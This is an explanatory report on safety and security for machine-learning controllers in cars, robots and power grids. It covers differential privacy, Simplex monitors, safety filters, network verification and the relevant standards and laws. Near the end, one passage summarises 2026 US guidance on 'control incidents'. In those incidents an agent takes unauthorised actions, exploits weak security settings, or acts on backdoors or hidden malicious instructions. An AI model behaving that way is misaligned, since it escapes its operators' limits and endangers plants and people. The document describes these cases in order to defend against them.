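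Operating data can also leak without an attack on a model if a manufacturer protects its servers badly. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (October 2026) reported that a researcher could access 13 million conversations recorded by home robots.

### Differential privacy and its cost

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change the result of a computation. A randomised algorithm *M* is *ε*-differentially private if

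*P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S)*

for every set of results *S* and any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one person's data. A smaller *ε* gives more protection. With *ε* = 1, a membership attack that wrongly flags 0.1 percent of outsiders can identify at most 0.27 percent of members, however clever it is.

For a total such as a district's electricity use, *Privacy-Preserving Analytics for Smart Meter (AMI) Data* (2025) describes adding random noise from a Laplace distribution with scale *Δ/ε*, where *Δ* is the most that one record can change the total. Suppose homes use 1 kilowatt on average and 10 at most, and *ε* is 1. The typical error, as a share of the total, is then:

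| What the company publishes | 100 homes | 10,000 homes |
|---|---|---|
| One total, with noise added centrally | 14% | 0.14% |
| 24 hourly totals that share the same *ε* | 339% | 3.4% |
| One total, with noise added by every meter | 141% | 14% |

The second row is much worse because privacy losses add up over repeated releases, a serious problem for systems that report continuously. In the third row, customers do not have to trust the company with their real readings, but the noise from all the meters accumulates. *Practical Implications of Implementing Local Differential Privacy for Smart grids* (2025) adds that this local version is vulnerable to manipulation, since a false reading can pass for noise.

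To protect training data, developers limit the size of each example's gradient and add noise before updating the model. Johansson and colleagues tried this on the electricity forecaster. At their strongest setting, the share of training records that the best attack identified fell from 7.1 to 3.3 percent, while the average forecast error rose by 19 percent. A grid operator that sized its reserves in proportion to this error would need 119 megawatts instead of 100. Limiting the gradients without adding noise achieved more than a third of the reduction in identified records and raised the error by only 4 percent, but it gives no formal privacy guarantee.

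The paper gives no *ε*, but the attack still flagged members 33 times as often as outsiders, so *ε* for a whole customer must be at least about 3.5 (ln 33). It could be far higher, because the method limits only the influence of single records, and each customer contributed 14,881 overlapping records.

A model trained with too much noise learns nothing useful. In *Federated Learning for Financial Forecasting* (2025), such a model predicted share prices almost at random. Share prices are much harder to predict than electricity demand, so the same noise might reduce accuracy less in a model that forecasts demand for a grid.

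Another option is microaggregation, which replaces the load profiles of similar customers with a group average. *Forecasting Anonymized Electricity Load Profiles* (2025) found that it had little effect on forecasts of total demand an hour ahead. However, microaggregation doesn't provide a privacy guarantee like the one measured by *ε*. In a group of five, someone who knows four of the profiles can calculate the fifth from the average.

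### Delay from on-device processing, secure hardware and encryption

Processing data on the device avoids sending it anywhere. According to Kurian and colleagues, a board with an Edge TPU can run a small image network at almost 400 frames per second, or about 2.5 milliseconds per image. Sending a 100-kilobyte image to the cloud over a 50-megabit link takes 16 milliseconds, and a network round trip might add another 30. Encrypting the image adds only about 0.1 milliseconds if the processor encrypts a gigabyte per second, but the cloud computer then decrypts the image to process it.

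Secure hardware isolates part of a processor so that even the computer's operator cannot read the data or the model there. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) found that this isolation slowed typical language model queries by less than 7 percent. The slowdown may be different on small chips in vehicles.

Homomorphic encryption lets the cloud compute on data without decrypting them, but much more slowly than on unencrypted data. *CryptoNets* (Gilad-Bachrach, Dowlin and colleagues, 2016) took 250 seconds to classify a batch of up to 4,096 small images of handwritten digits. Later methods are much faster, but a large network in a fast control loop would need to answer within milliseconds.

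The last column shows how far a car travels during the delay at 20 metres per second:

| Method | Delay | Who could still learn something | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the device | 2.5 ms | Someone with physical access to the chip | 5 cm |
| On the device, in secure hardware 7% slower | 2.7 ms | Someone who can measure side channels | 5 cm |
| Cloud, with encryption in transit | 46 ms plus computing time | The cloud operator | At least 0.9 m |
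| Cloud, with homomorphic encryption (2016) | 250 s | An observer of when and how much data the car sends | 5 km |

On-device processing is the natural choice for a car's brakes, although it gives every buyer a copy of the model. A power company can wait four minutes for a forecast of tomorrow's electricity demand, so it has more freedom to use slower methods that hide customers' readings from its cloud provider.

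## Backup controllers, safety filters and formal verification

A neural network can produce outputs fast enough to control a car's brakes, but nobody can show that those outputs will always be right. Engineers can still guarantee some of the car's behaviour without trusting the network. A backup controller can take over while the car can still stop, or a safety filter can change any command that would lead to an unsafe state. Formal verification instead proves that the network's outputs stay within stated limits for every input in a given range, regardless of how it was trained.

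Backup controllers and safety filters are forms of runtime assurance because they act while the system is running. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* describes this as separating capability from authority. The learned controller proposes actions, but they take effect only if a simpler mechanism allows them.

### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture combines a learned controller, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a monitor that decides which of them is in charge. In every control period, it works as follows:

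1. The sensors measure the state of the system.
2. The learned controller proposes a command.
3. The monitor predicts the state that this command would lead to by the next check.
4. If the simple controller could still recover from that state, the monitor lets the command through. Otherwise the simple controller takes over.
5. The learned controller regains control only when the system is well inside the safe region, so that the two don't alternate rapidly.

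If *R* is the set of states from which the simple controller can recover, the rule for letting a command through is

*x̂(t+1) ∈ R*,

where *x̂(t+1)* is the predicted state.

Suppose a car drives at *v* = 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle, and the simple controller can only brake, at *b* = 8 metres per second squared. The car needs *v²/(2b)* = 400/16 = 25 metres to stop. If the controller takes over 24 metres from the obstacle, the car hits it at 4 metres per second, even though the braking works perfectly.

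Switching at exactly 25 metres is also risky if the monitor checks only ten times a second. If the learned controller accelerates at 3 metres per second squared until the next check, the car will be 2 metres closer and will need 25.8 metres to stop. The monitor therefore has to switch at about 27.8 metres.

The simple controller only has to keep the system safe, not do the learned controller's job. Stopping can still create hazards, as stalled robotaxis have shown. A second copy of the network would tend to repeat the first one's mistakes, so *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends functional redundancy, which means using a different algorithm or a different kind of sensor.

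### Tests on a pendulum and a rover

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues built two such systems in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). In both, the learned controller ran on Linux, while the simple controller and the monitor ran in an isolated part of the same computer. The isolation is meant to keep a crash or break-in on the learned controller's side from spreading to the simple controller and the monitor.

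One system balanced a pendulum upright with a motor. A neural network with 769 parameters normally controlled it, and a standard linear controller served as the backup. The researchers approximated the recoverable region by

*xᵀPx < 1*,

where *x* contains two angles and their rates of change, and the matrix *P* determines the region's shape. The backup took over when the value reached 1 and handed control back when it fell below 0.1. After a strong push, the monitor switched in time and the backup restored the balance.

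This monitor checked the current state instead of predicting the next one, which saved computing time. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a full guarantee requires the prediction, because a single bad command could push the pendulum beyond recovery before the next check. This never happened in their tests, and the region of recoverable states they used was probably much smaller than the true one. The network took up to 3.98 milliseconds of each 4-millisecond control period to produce its output, so the monitor also checked that outputs arrived on time.

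The other system was a small rover that drove along a corridor using lidar. The monitor limited its speed to 1.5 metres per second near walls and obstacles, then to 1 metre per second, and then stopped it. In one test, the researchers made the learned side command nearly 3 metres per second straight towards a wall, and the rover stopped before reaching it. When they threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover, the monitor sent a stop command within one lidar cycle of 100 milliseconds.

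The researchers also simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands, raising the maximum from 1 to 2 metres per second. The rover swerved more, and the monitor repeatedly limited its speed near the walls, but the rover completed the course without an emergency stop. The attack was mild, and the researchers built it into the software instead of hacking the rover.

The speed limits did not affect normal driving, because the network never commanded more than 1 metre per second. But the safe side took up two of the rover's processor cores, and a person had to confirm each emergency stop before the network could resume. The researchers kept the safety zones at the sides small, since larger ones would have caused many false stops in a corridor only 2 metres wide. They did not compare collision rates or travel times with and without the monitor, so the experiments show that the mechanism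 works but don't measure how much safety it adds.

### Safety filters and control barrier functions

A safety filter changes the learned controller's commands only as much as necessary. Engineers first define a function *h(x)* that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, a natural choice is

*h = d − v²/(2b)*,

where *d* is the gap, *v* the speed and *b* the strongest braking. This is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop. The filter then picks the command *u* closest to the learned controller's command that satisfies

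*ḣ(x, u) ≥ −γh(x)*.

Here *ḣ* is the rate at which *h* changes, and *γ* is a positive constant. The condition lets *h* shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero, so a system that starts in a safe state stays safe. If every safe state has an available command that meets the condition, *h* is a control barrier function.

For the car, the gap shrinks at the rate *v*, so an acceleration *a* gives *ḣ = −v − va/b*. Putting this into the condition and solving for *a* gives

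*a ≤ b(γh/v − 1)*.

At 20 metres per second, with *b* = 8 metres per second squared and *γ* = 1 per second, the limits are:

| Gap | *h* | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 65 m | 40 m | 8 m/s² |
| 45 m | 20 m | 0 (may hold speed) |
| 35 m | 10 m | −4 m/s² (moderate braking) |
| 25 m | 0 m | −8 m/s² (full braking) |

Full braking always meets the condition in a safe state, so the filter always has at least one command it can permit. Finding such a function is much harder for a walking robot or a chemical reactor, where no single manoeuvre is always safe.

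A filter intervenes more gradually than a Simplex monitor, but it has to solve an optimisation problem in every control period. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), filters can also cause chattering, or rapid switching between commands. A Simplex monitor, by contrast, hands control to the backup unnecessarily often if engineers can prove recovery only for a small region. The paper's design therefore uses several backup controllers and determines during operation which region is safe in the current situation. It kept a path-following robot safe under injected faults, both in simulation and in physical tests.

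### When the measured distance is wrong

The filter's protection depends on accurate measurements. Suppose the sensor overestimates every gap by 10 metres, and the learned controller tries to hold 20 metres per second. The filter starts braking when the sensor reports 45 metres, but the obstacle is only 35 metres away. Although the filter follows its rule exactly, the car hits the obstacle at about 11 metres per second (40 km/h), and the filter still calculates a positive *h* at the moment of impact.

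A measurement-robust filter requires the condition to hold for every state that is compatible with the measurement. If the reported gap *d̂* is never wrong by more than *ε*, the worst case is that the obstacle is *ε* metres closer than reported. The filter therefore uses

*h = d̂ − ε − v²/(2b)*.

With *ε* = 10 metres, the calculated *h* is never larger than the true one, so the car stops in time. The price is a lower speed, even when the sensor is accurate:

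| Reported gap | Highest safe speed, no allowance | Allowance of 1 m | Allowance of 10 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 28.3 m/s | 28.0 m/s | 25.3 m/s |
| 25 m | 20.0 m/s | 19.6 m/s | 15.5 m/s |
| 15 m | 15.5 m/s | 15.0 m/s | 8.9 m/s |
| 10 m | 12.6 m/s | 12.0 m/s | 0 |

An allowance of 1 metre for sensor error barely restricts the car, but with an allowance of 10 metres it can't drive up to a junction or park. A better sensor therefore lets a car with a safety guarantee drive faster as well as more safely. In more complicated systems, a large allowance can leave the filter with no command that is safe in every state the system might be in.

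### Computing bounds on a network's outputs

Formal verification computes limits on a neural network's outputs that hold for every input in a given range. Testing the network, even on a million inputs, does not guarantee how it behaves on the inputs in between. Many networks consist of weighted sums and neurons that replace negative values with zero, and for both operations the range of results is easy to calculate from the range of inputs.

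A very small network with two neurons shows the method and its main difficulty:

*y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)*, with *x* between −1 and 1.

Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so *y* lies between 0 and 2. This range is correct but too wide, because the two neurons are never active at the same time, so *y* never exceeds 1. If the specification requires *y* to stay below 1.5, the calculation can't prove that it does. The verifier can then split the problem into *x* ≥ 0 and *x* ≤ 0. In each half, one neuron always outputs zero, so the upper limit falls to 1 and the proof succeeds.

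This method, branch-and-bound, gives exact answers if the verifier splits often enough. But each neuron that could be either active or inactive can double the number of cases, so 300 such neurons can produce up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The best verifiers avoid most of the splitting by tracking how each neuron's output depends on the inputs, and they process many cases at once on a graphics processor.

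### From ACAS Xu to the 2026 competition

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, became the standard test for neural network verification. Each of its 45 small networks has 300 neurons, takes five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft, and recommends a turn. In 2017 Katz and colleagues formulated ten properties that the networks should have. One forbids the advice "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Four of the properties apply to all 45 networks and six apply to one network each, which gives 186 cases to verify.

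The original verification took from seconds to days per question, and some runs never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three of the 13 competing programs answered all 186 questions, with a limit of just under two minutes for each. These programs proved that the property holds in 139 cases and found counterexamples, inputs for which the network violates the property, in the other 47.

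The competition has grown quickly. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, counted 16 groups of problems in the main track, and a year later there were 24. The winner in 2026, α,β-CROWN, answered 94 percent of the main track's 3,373 questions. Its results for some of the groups were:

| Problem | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
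|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Predicted settings for a power grid | 4,000–680,000 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classification of everyday photographs | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

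The difficulty of verifying a network depends as much on the range of inputs as on the number of parameters. Some of the questions about the largest network allowed changes to only one pixel. In another group, the winner proved 93 of 100 claims about cameras on indoor robots, but these covered camera movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre, far less than the vibration of a moving robot. The traffic sign questions allowed every pixel to change by between 1 and 15 brightness steps, and the winner proved none of them.

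The power grid problem is closer to what an operator needs. A neural network predicts how to run the generators for a given demand, and the verifier checks by how much the prediction could violate physical limits, such as the capacity of a line, if demand varies slightly. Even here, the variations don't exactly follow the laws of physics.

The open challenges listed in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) include scale and the limited range of properties that people can express. There is no pixel-level specification of a pedestrian, so verifiers mostly check whether small changes to known images alter the model's output.

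Verifiers can also be wrong. In a competition between verifiers, Ladner and colleagues recorded one incorrect result for the winner, 94 for the program in fourth place and 955 for an early prototype, though some of these were counted because the program failed to supply a counterexample. Vibecheck, which two researchers created in two months with an AI coding tool, came second and had no incorrect results. Rounding is another problem, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic while the computer that runs the network rounds every result. The organisers eventually want to require proofs that can be checked separately, so that users do not have to trust the verifier.

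### Reachable states in a closed loop

A limit on one command doesn't show that a vehicle stays safe, because each command changes the next input. Reachability analysis follows the whole loop. It starts with a set of possible states *X₀* and computes a set for each later step such that

*X_(t+1)* contains *f(x, π(x), w)* for every *x* in *X_t* and every *w* in *W*.

Here *f* describes the physical system, *π* is the network and *W* is the set of possible disturbances. If none of the computed sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for all the starting states and disturbances considered. If one does, the result is inconclusive, because the computed set may be larger than the true one.

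The lane-keeping car shows how quickly such sets can grow. With *x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.1u(t)* and *u = −2(x + e)*, it stays within 0.5 metres of the middle if it starts there and the camera error *e* never exceeds 0.5 metres. Suppose a verifier computes the ranges of *x* and *u* separately and ignores that *u* steers against *x*. If *r* is the largest possible deviation, the next one is then

*r + 0.2(r + 0.5) = 1.2r + 0.1*.

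After ten steps, or one second, this gives a limit of 5.7 metres. The limit is valid but too large to rule out that the car has left the road.

In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) keep track of such connections by treating the network and the physical system as one large calculation. They tested their program on 12 standard problems. It certified six of the eight systems that met their specifications and computed reachable sets for the four that did not. An adaptive cruise control with six state variables took half a second for 50 steps. A simple wheeled robot took 79 seconds, compared with four and a half hours for an older program and 13 seconds for a competing one.

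Akinwande and colleagues conclude that current verification programs can't handle the network sizes and dynamics of real autonomous systems. None of the six programs they compared could handle a quadrotor drone with 12 state variables or a docking spacecraft with four. The controllers in these problems receive numbers such as speed and position, not camera images. The analysis replaces continuous motion with separate time steps, so the proof applies to that approximation.

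### What the guarantees assume

All of these guarantees can fail if an assumption about the sensors, the physical model or the attacker is false. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 50 metres to stop if a wet road limits its braking to 4 metres per second squared. If the backup controller takes over 25 metres from an obstacle, the car hits it at 14 metres per second. An attack that hides an obstacle from the lidar is worse than a 10-metre distance error, because the filter has nothing to brake for, however large its safety margin.

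The rover's monitor is isolated from the internet, but it relies on a VLP-16 lidar, and researchers have shown that lasers can add and remove points in that model's data. An attacker could therefore use a laser to mislead the monitor without breaking into the system. A different kind of sensor on the safe side would make this harder, provided its errors have a known limit.

Still, these assumptions are much easier to examine than a neural network. Engineers can measure a car's braking on wet roads, and the car can use a lower value of *b* when it rains. They can also measure a distance sensor's error in ordinary use. If the car decelerates less than the model predicts, software can detect this in the first moments of braking and increase the safety margin for the rest of the trip.

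Cameras are harder because nobody has a formula for every possible image. In one of the 2026 competition's problems, a neural network steers an aircraft along a taxiway by camera. A second network feeds it images generated from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent the surroundings. The verifier therefore has to consider ranges for only four numbers, and the best programs settled all 60 questions, 59 of them with a proof. The proofs apply only to images that the second network can generate, which may not include ones with a sticker on the tarmac or glare from a low sun.

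A safety filter's guarantee can cover some attacks. In the two-sensor state estimator, which averages the readings and has an alarm threshold of 0.5, the readings can differ by at most 0.71 without an alarm. If an attacker controls one sensor and triggers no alarm, the average is within 0.35 of the honest sensor's reading. The filter can add the honest sensor's own error to this 0.35 and use the sum as *ε*. Any attack that the detector misses is then too small to defeat the filter.

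*Plant Equivalent Controller Realizations for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (Huisman, Lefeber and colleagues, 2025) extends this reasoning to a whole control loop. The method computes the set of all states that an attacker could cause without setting off the alarm. It then chooses the controller with the smallest such set from among controllers that behave identically when there are no disturbances or attacks. The system therefore becomes more resistant to attacks without losing its normal performance, as shown in a simulation of four connected water tanks.

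They assume an attacker who may know the plant, the controller and the detector completely, which is a stronger opponent than many defences allow for. But the guarantee requires an accurate linear model, disturbances with known limits and a secure connection from the controller to the actuators. The operator must also assume in advance which sensors an attacker could reach, and the remaining sensors must provide enough information to keep the state estimation error bounded.

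## What standards, laws and security agencies require

Verification and safety filters cost money, and a company that recommends films can do without them. Cars, machines and power grids need them, partly because the harm these systems cause can be irreversible, such as a crushed hand. The harm can also affect people who never chose the system, such as a cyclist who cannot check the neural network in an approaching car. A power failure can also disrupt other infrastructure, because water pumps and mobile phone masts need electricity.

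### The case against waiting for certainty

A learned component can be safer than what it replaces without being perfect. Waymo's cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas, so a rule that kept such cars off the road until someone proved them safe would lead to more deaths.

Suppose human drivers in a region cause 100 deaths a year, and a new system would either halve that number or double it. If *p* is the probability that it halves the number, replacing all drivers at once saves lives on average when

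*50p > 100(1 − p)*, or *p* > 2/3.

A regulator who insisted on 99 percent certainty would reject many systems worth having. A limited trial is better than approving or rejecting a system outright. In a trial with 1 percent of the traffic, a bad system would cause about one additional death a year. But it would take years to tell from deaths alone whether the system was good or bad, since there would be one death every two years with the good system and two a year with the bad one.

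The argument is weaker in industrial plants, where a learned component often replaces or supplements a simple controller that engineers understand well, and the expected gain is usually efficiency.

Road regulators generally compare automated vehicles with human drivers rather than requiring proof that no harm will occur. The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles suggest a limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, based on accident data for ordinary vehicles. At an average of 30 miles per hour, the US road death rate is roughly three times that limit. Showing that a vehicle meets the limit by driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death, about twice what Waymo's cars had driven by June 2026 if they averaged 20 miles per hour. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", which is stricter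 than a comparison with all drivers.

In the US, manufacturers certify their own cars and do not need government approval before sale. The regulator can demand a recall if a defect poses an unreasonable risk. A good average safety record does not protect a company from a recall, as Waymo's school bus and construction-zone cases show.

### The December 2025 guidance for plant operators

CISA and ASD's ACSC published the most detailed official advice on machine learning components in industrial plants, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, on 3 December 2025. Its four voluntary principles are to understand AI, consider whether and how to use it in the plant, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes.

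The agencies list ten risks, summarised here with the main consequences they expect:

| Risk | How it arises | Consequences for the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Someone manipulates data, models or software | Lost availability, bypassed safety measures, further break-ins |
| Data quality | Good sensor data are hard to collect across a plant | Less safety and availability |
| Drift | The process changes after training | Less safety, availability and productivity |
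| Poor explainability | Nobody can tell why the model decided as it did | Slower recovery, harder troubleshooting |
| Operator overload | False alarms distract staff | Unnecessary downtime, human error |
| Compliance | The model leaves no adequate audit trail | Financial and reputational damage |
| Dependency | Staff lose manual skills | Dependence on the technology |
| Interoperability | Old equipment uses different protocols and formats | Higher maintenance costs, harder recovery |
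| Complexity | The system has more parts | Safety risks, harder troubleshooting |
| Reliability | The model gives wrong or invented answers | Unsafe conditions, equipment damage, production halts |

CISA and ASD's ACSC conclude that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in a plant. They point out that these models can invent plausible but false information, and that developers usually build randomness into their answers. A safety function that can respond differently to the same pressure reading would be very hard to certify.

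The words "such as" leave the boundary unclear. In the same guidance, the possible uses of AI in local controllers include small pre-trained models that help maintain a known safe state, which looks like a safety task. A reasonable reading is that a small model may help keep a process safe if something simpler can override it, but a language model shouldn't make the decision at all.

Before buying, operators should ask whether an established technology would do the job. The agencies illustrate this with a fictional generator. A model should predict its failures 30 days ahead, reduce downtime by 25 percent and cut maintenance costs by 15 percent. The only risk the agencies state in the example is that staff might replace equipment too early, but a missed failure could be much worse. They also require false alarms to be "rare" without giving a number, although the detector's usefulness depends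 heavily on the false alarm rate.

The agencies also want operators' contracts with suppliers to specify which AI features a product contains, where the models run and whether the supplier may train on the plant's data. They want operators to be able to switch AI features off, and suppliers to tell customers when they find signs that a model can give improper advice.

### Failsafes, one-way data and human approval

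Every process that uses AI should be able to fall back on conventional automation or manual operation. Operators should set thresholds for this in advance, such as the accuracy below which the conventional controller takes over. Their safety procedures and incident plans should also cover the ways the model could fail and explain how to bypass or replace it.

Plants may not be able to operate manually for long enough. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security*, cites a SANS survey in which only 15 percent of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours. For most plants, keeping the conventional controller installed and tested is therefore probably the more important part of the advice.

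CISA and ASD's ACSC prefer designs in which the plant pushes readings out to the model and the model has no persistent connection back into the plant. A data diode enforces this in hardware, for instance with an optical link that has a transmitter at the plant's end and only a receiver at the model's end. Someone who breaks into the model's cloud server then can't use the link to reach the plant. The model's advice can't return over the link either, so a person or a separate, controlled channel has to bring it back. The diode also doesn't prevent poisoning, because it lets false readings through to the model along with true ones.

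The agencies advise against letting AI control equipment without a human in the loop. An AI's maintenance recommendation can go through the plant's normal process for approving changes. Active control is harder to supervise, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. If a controller issues ten commands a second and a person needs 20 seconds to check one, 200 more will have gone out in the meantime. For such systems, the agencies suggest using fixed safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to trigger human intervention. This is similar to a runtime monitor, except that a person makes the decision, which would be too slow for a car's brakes.

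### What US agencies added in 2026

*Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced in April 2026 that NIST would write a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. The profile is meant to address deterministic behaviour, graceful degradation, fail-safe operation and robustness against adversaries at every stage of a model's life. Examples include robots with several kinds of sensor and deterministic fail-safe controllers, and plant monitors that check whether conditions have left the range in which the model was verified. The aims are sensible, but the note sets no requirements, and Sheh and Stanley still ask operators which problems they have.

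Later that month, CISA published *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with the Departments of War, Energy and State and the FBI. Zero trust means that no user or device gets access just because it is already inside the network, and that defenders assume a break-in has happened. CISA considers it neither reasonable nor feasible to apply office methods wholesale to plants. For example, plants need emergency accounts that bypass the normal login checks and leave a record.

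According to the guide, most plant networks have neither authentication nor encryption. An attacker who reaches such a network can therefore send a machine learning model false readings without breaking any cryptography. The guide puts integrity first and recommends digital signatures before encryption. Encryption can add delay, and an expired certificate may stop encrypted traffic, whereas signed, unencrypted messages can still get through.

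The guide also recommends dividing the network into zones that can keep running on their own, with safety systems separated from ordinary controls. Shutting down may be right if defenders find an intruder in the safety network, because it limits the damage to lost money, but the plant might keep running if the intruder is on a disconnected engineering computer. For anomaly detection, it distinguishes statistical baselines, which need training periods that cover every way the plant operates, from specifications of valid behaviour.

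In October, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) set out ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents. "Super intelligence" is the US administration's current term for AI. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The practices may also apply to companies that deploy these agents. NSA (2026) urged all organisations that use the technology to adopt the practices.

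In this document, a control incident is one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break its operator's limits, such as using physical actuators without authorisation. The agencies advise giving agents only the access they need, restricting their network connections to an approved list and building a way to stop them quickly. Developers should expect agents to find and exploit weak security settings frequently. Stopping an agent safely in a plant depends on the failsafes in the 2025 guidance.

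The definition excludes actions caused by a planted backdoor or by malicious instructions hidden in an agent's input, because an adversary directed them. The robot that puts a part in the wrong place would count as a control incident if it did so on its own, but not if someone had shown it the backdoor's trigger. Operators often won't know which of these happened when they have to respond.

NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists an update to the agency's incident-response guidelines as future work. NIST (2026) is also taking comments until 18 December on a new, agent-focused draft of its attack taxonomy.

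There is disagreement over whether voluntary advice is enough. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, argue that the use of AI in US infrastructure is growing faster than the ability to safeguard it. OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration. Greig (2026), in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*, reported that the coalition, an industry group, has also asked CISA for binding rules on operational technology owned by federal agencies, citing recent attacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 states. Many of the affected devices had default passwords or none, or should never have been connected to the internet. The attackers did not need to fool a model, so a plant with a limited budget should probably fix its passwords before it tries to defend against adversarial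 examples.

### EU law and its dates

The EU has gone further and made some requirements binding, though most do not apply yet:

| Law and duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act: reporting of exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents | 11 September 2026 |
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act: high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as safety components in infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
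| Cyber Resilience Act: remaining duties | 11 December 2027 |
| AI Act: high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover | 2 August 2028 |

The AI Act's two dates were originally August 2026 and August 2027. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them, largely because the technical standards companies need to show compliance were late.

The Act's high-risk systems include safety components used in road traffic management or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Its preamble excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. A model that monitors a water main for dangerous pressure would therefore probably be high-risk, while one that monitors the same network for intruders would not, even if both used the same readings.

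Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to maintain it throughout their lives. The provider's instructions must state the system's accuracy and how it was measured. Robustness includes withstanding errors and faults in the system and its surroundings, and the Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve it. Systems that keep learning in use must be designed to limit the risk that their biased outputs become future training data.

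The article's security provisions require providers to take measures, "where appropriate", against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. This is unusually specific for a law, but it sets no numerical threshold. A defence that stops half of all sticker attacks might be appropriate for one product and inadequate for another. Providers of infrastructure components normally judge this themselves, without an outside assessor. After a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the provider has two days to inform the authorities, compared with 15 for most other serious incidents.

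The Cyber Resilience Act applies to most products with software that can connect to a device or network, including industrial controllers and many robots. Manufacturers must assess the risks, sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and supply security updates, usually for at least five years. They must give a first warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a vulnerability. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, which could well include a model's susceptibility to a printed adversarial patch, though updates fix that kind of weakness less reliably than they fix ordinary software bugs.

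The Machinery Regulation requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard. Machines with "self-evolving" behaviour must stay within their defined task and movement space and keep records of safety-related decisions for a year. If such behaviour comes from machine learning and performs a safety function, an independent body must assess it. It is unclear from the wording whether this covers networks whose parameters stay fixed after training, which include most networks in today's machines.

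### Industrial safety standards

CISA and ASD's ACSC note that current AI standards mostly suit office systems, and that AI may not meet the safety standards that plants have to follow. The basic safety standard is IEC 61508, which sorts safety functions into four levels. At the strictest level, a continuously operating function must average less than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. The 2010 edition recommends against using AI to correct faults at the upper three levels. Keeping the learned component outside the safety function, as in a Simplex system, avoids this problem because engineers then only have to certify the monitor, the backup controller and whatever those two rely on.

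The corresponding security standard, IEC 62443, grades protection by the threat a system must withstand, from accidental misuse to attack by a well-funded group with specialist skills. These grades can't be converted to or from grades based on failure rates, because a valve controller can have a very low failure rate and still have no password.

### Which vehicle standard covers which failure

The AI Act leaves cars largely to the EU's separate system of vehicle approval, and the Cyber Resilience Act exempts them. Three documents from ISO, the international standards body, and one UN regulation divide the problem by cause:

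| Failure | ISO 26262 (2018) | ISO 21448 (2022) | ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | UN Regulation 155 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation flips a bit in the network's weights | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| The network overlooks a cyclist in fog | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| An intruder replaces the network's weights | No | No | Not its focus | Yes |
| A poster makes the network see a stop sign | No | The weakness, not the attack | The weakness | Arguable |

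ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, in which a part doesn't do what its designers specified. ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but whose design isn't good enough for the situation, such as a camera in low sun. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both to learned components, with requirements for the training data and for the argument that remaining errors are tolerable. It is a publicly available specification, a preliminary document that ISO can publish faster than a full standard. UN Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to manage cyber threats over a vehicle's whole life. The ISO documents are voluntary, but the UN regulation has applied to all new cars in the EU since July 2024. The US isn't part of the agreement behind the regulation.

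Neither the ISO standards nor the UN regulation clearly covers a poster put on a wall to make a car's neural network see a road sign. ISO 26262 doesn't apply because nothing in the car has malfunctioned. ISO 21448 would cover the network's tendency to see signs in advertisements, but it excludes cybersecurity threats. The UN regulation covers threats to a vehicle's electrical and electronic components, which the poster doesn't touch. The nearest example in the regulation's list of threats is someone using a magnet to mislead a sensor in the gearbox.

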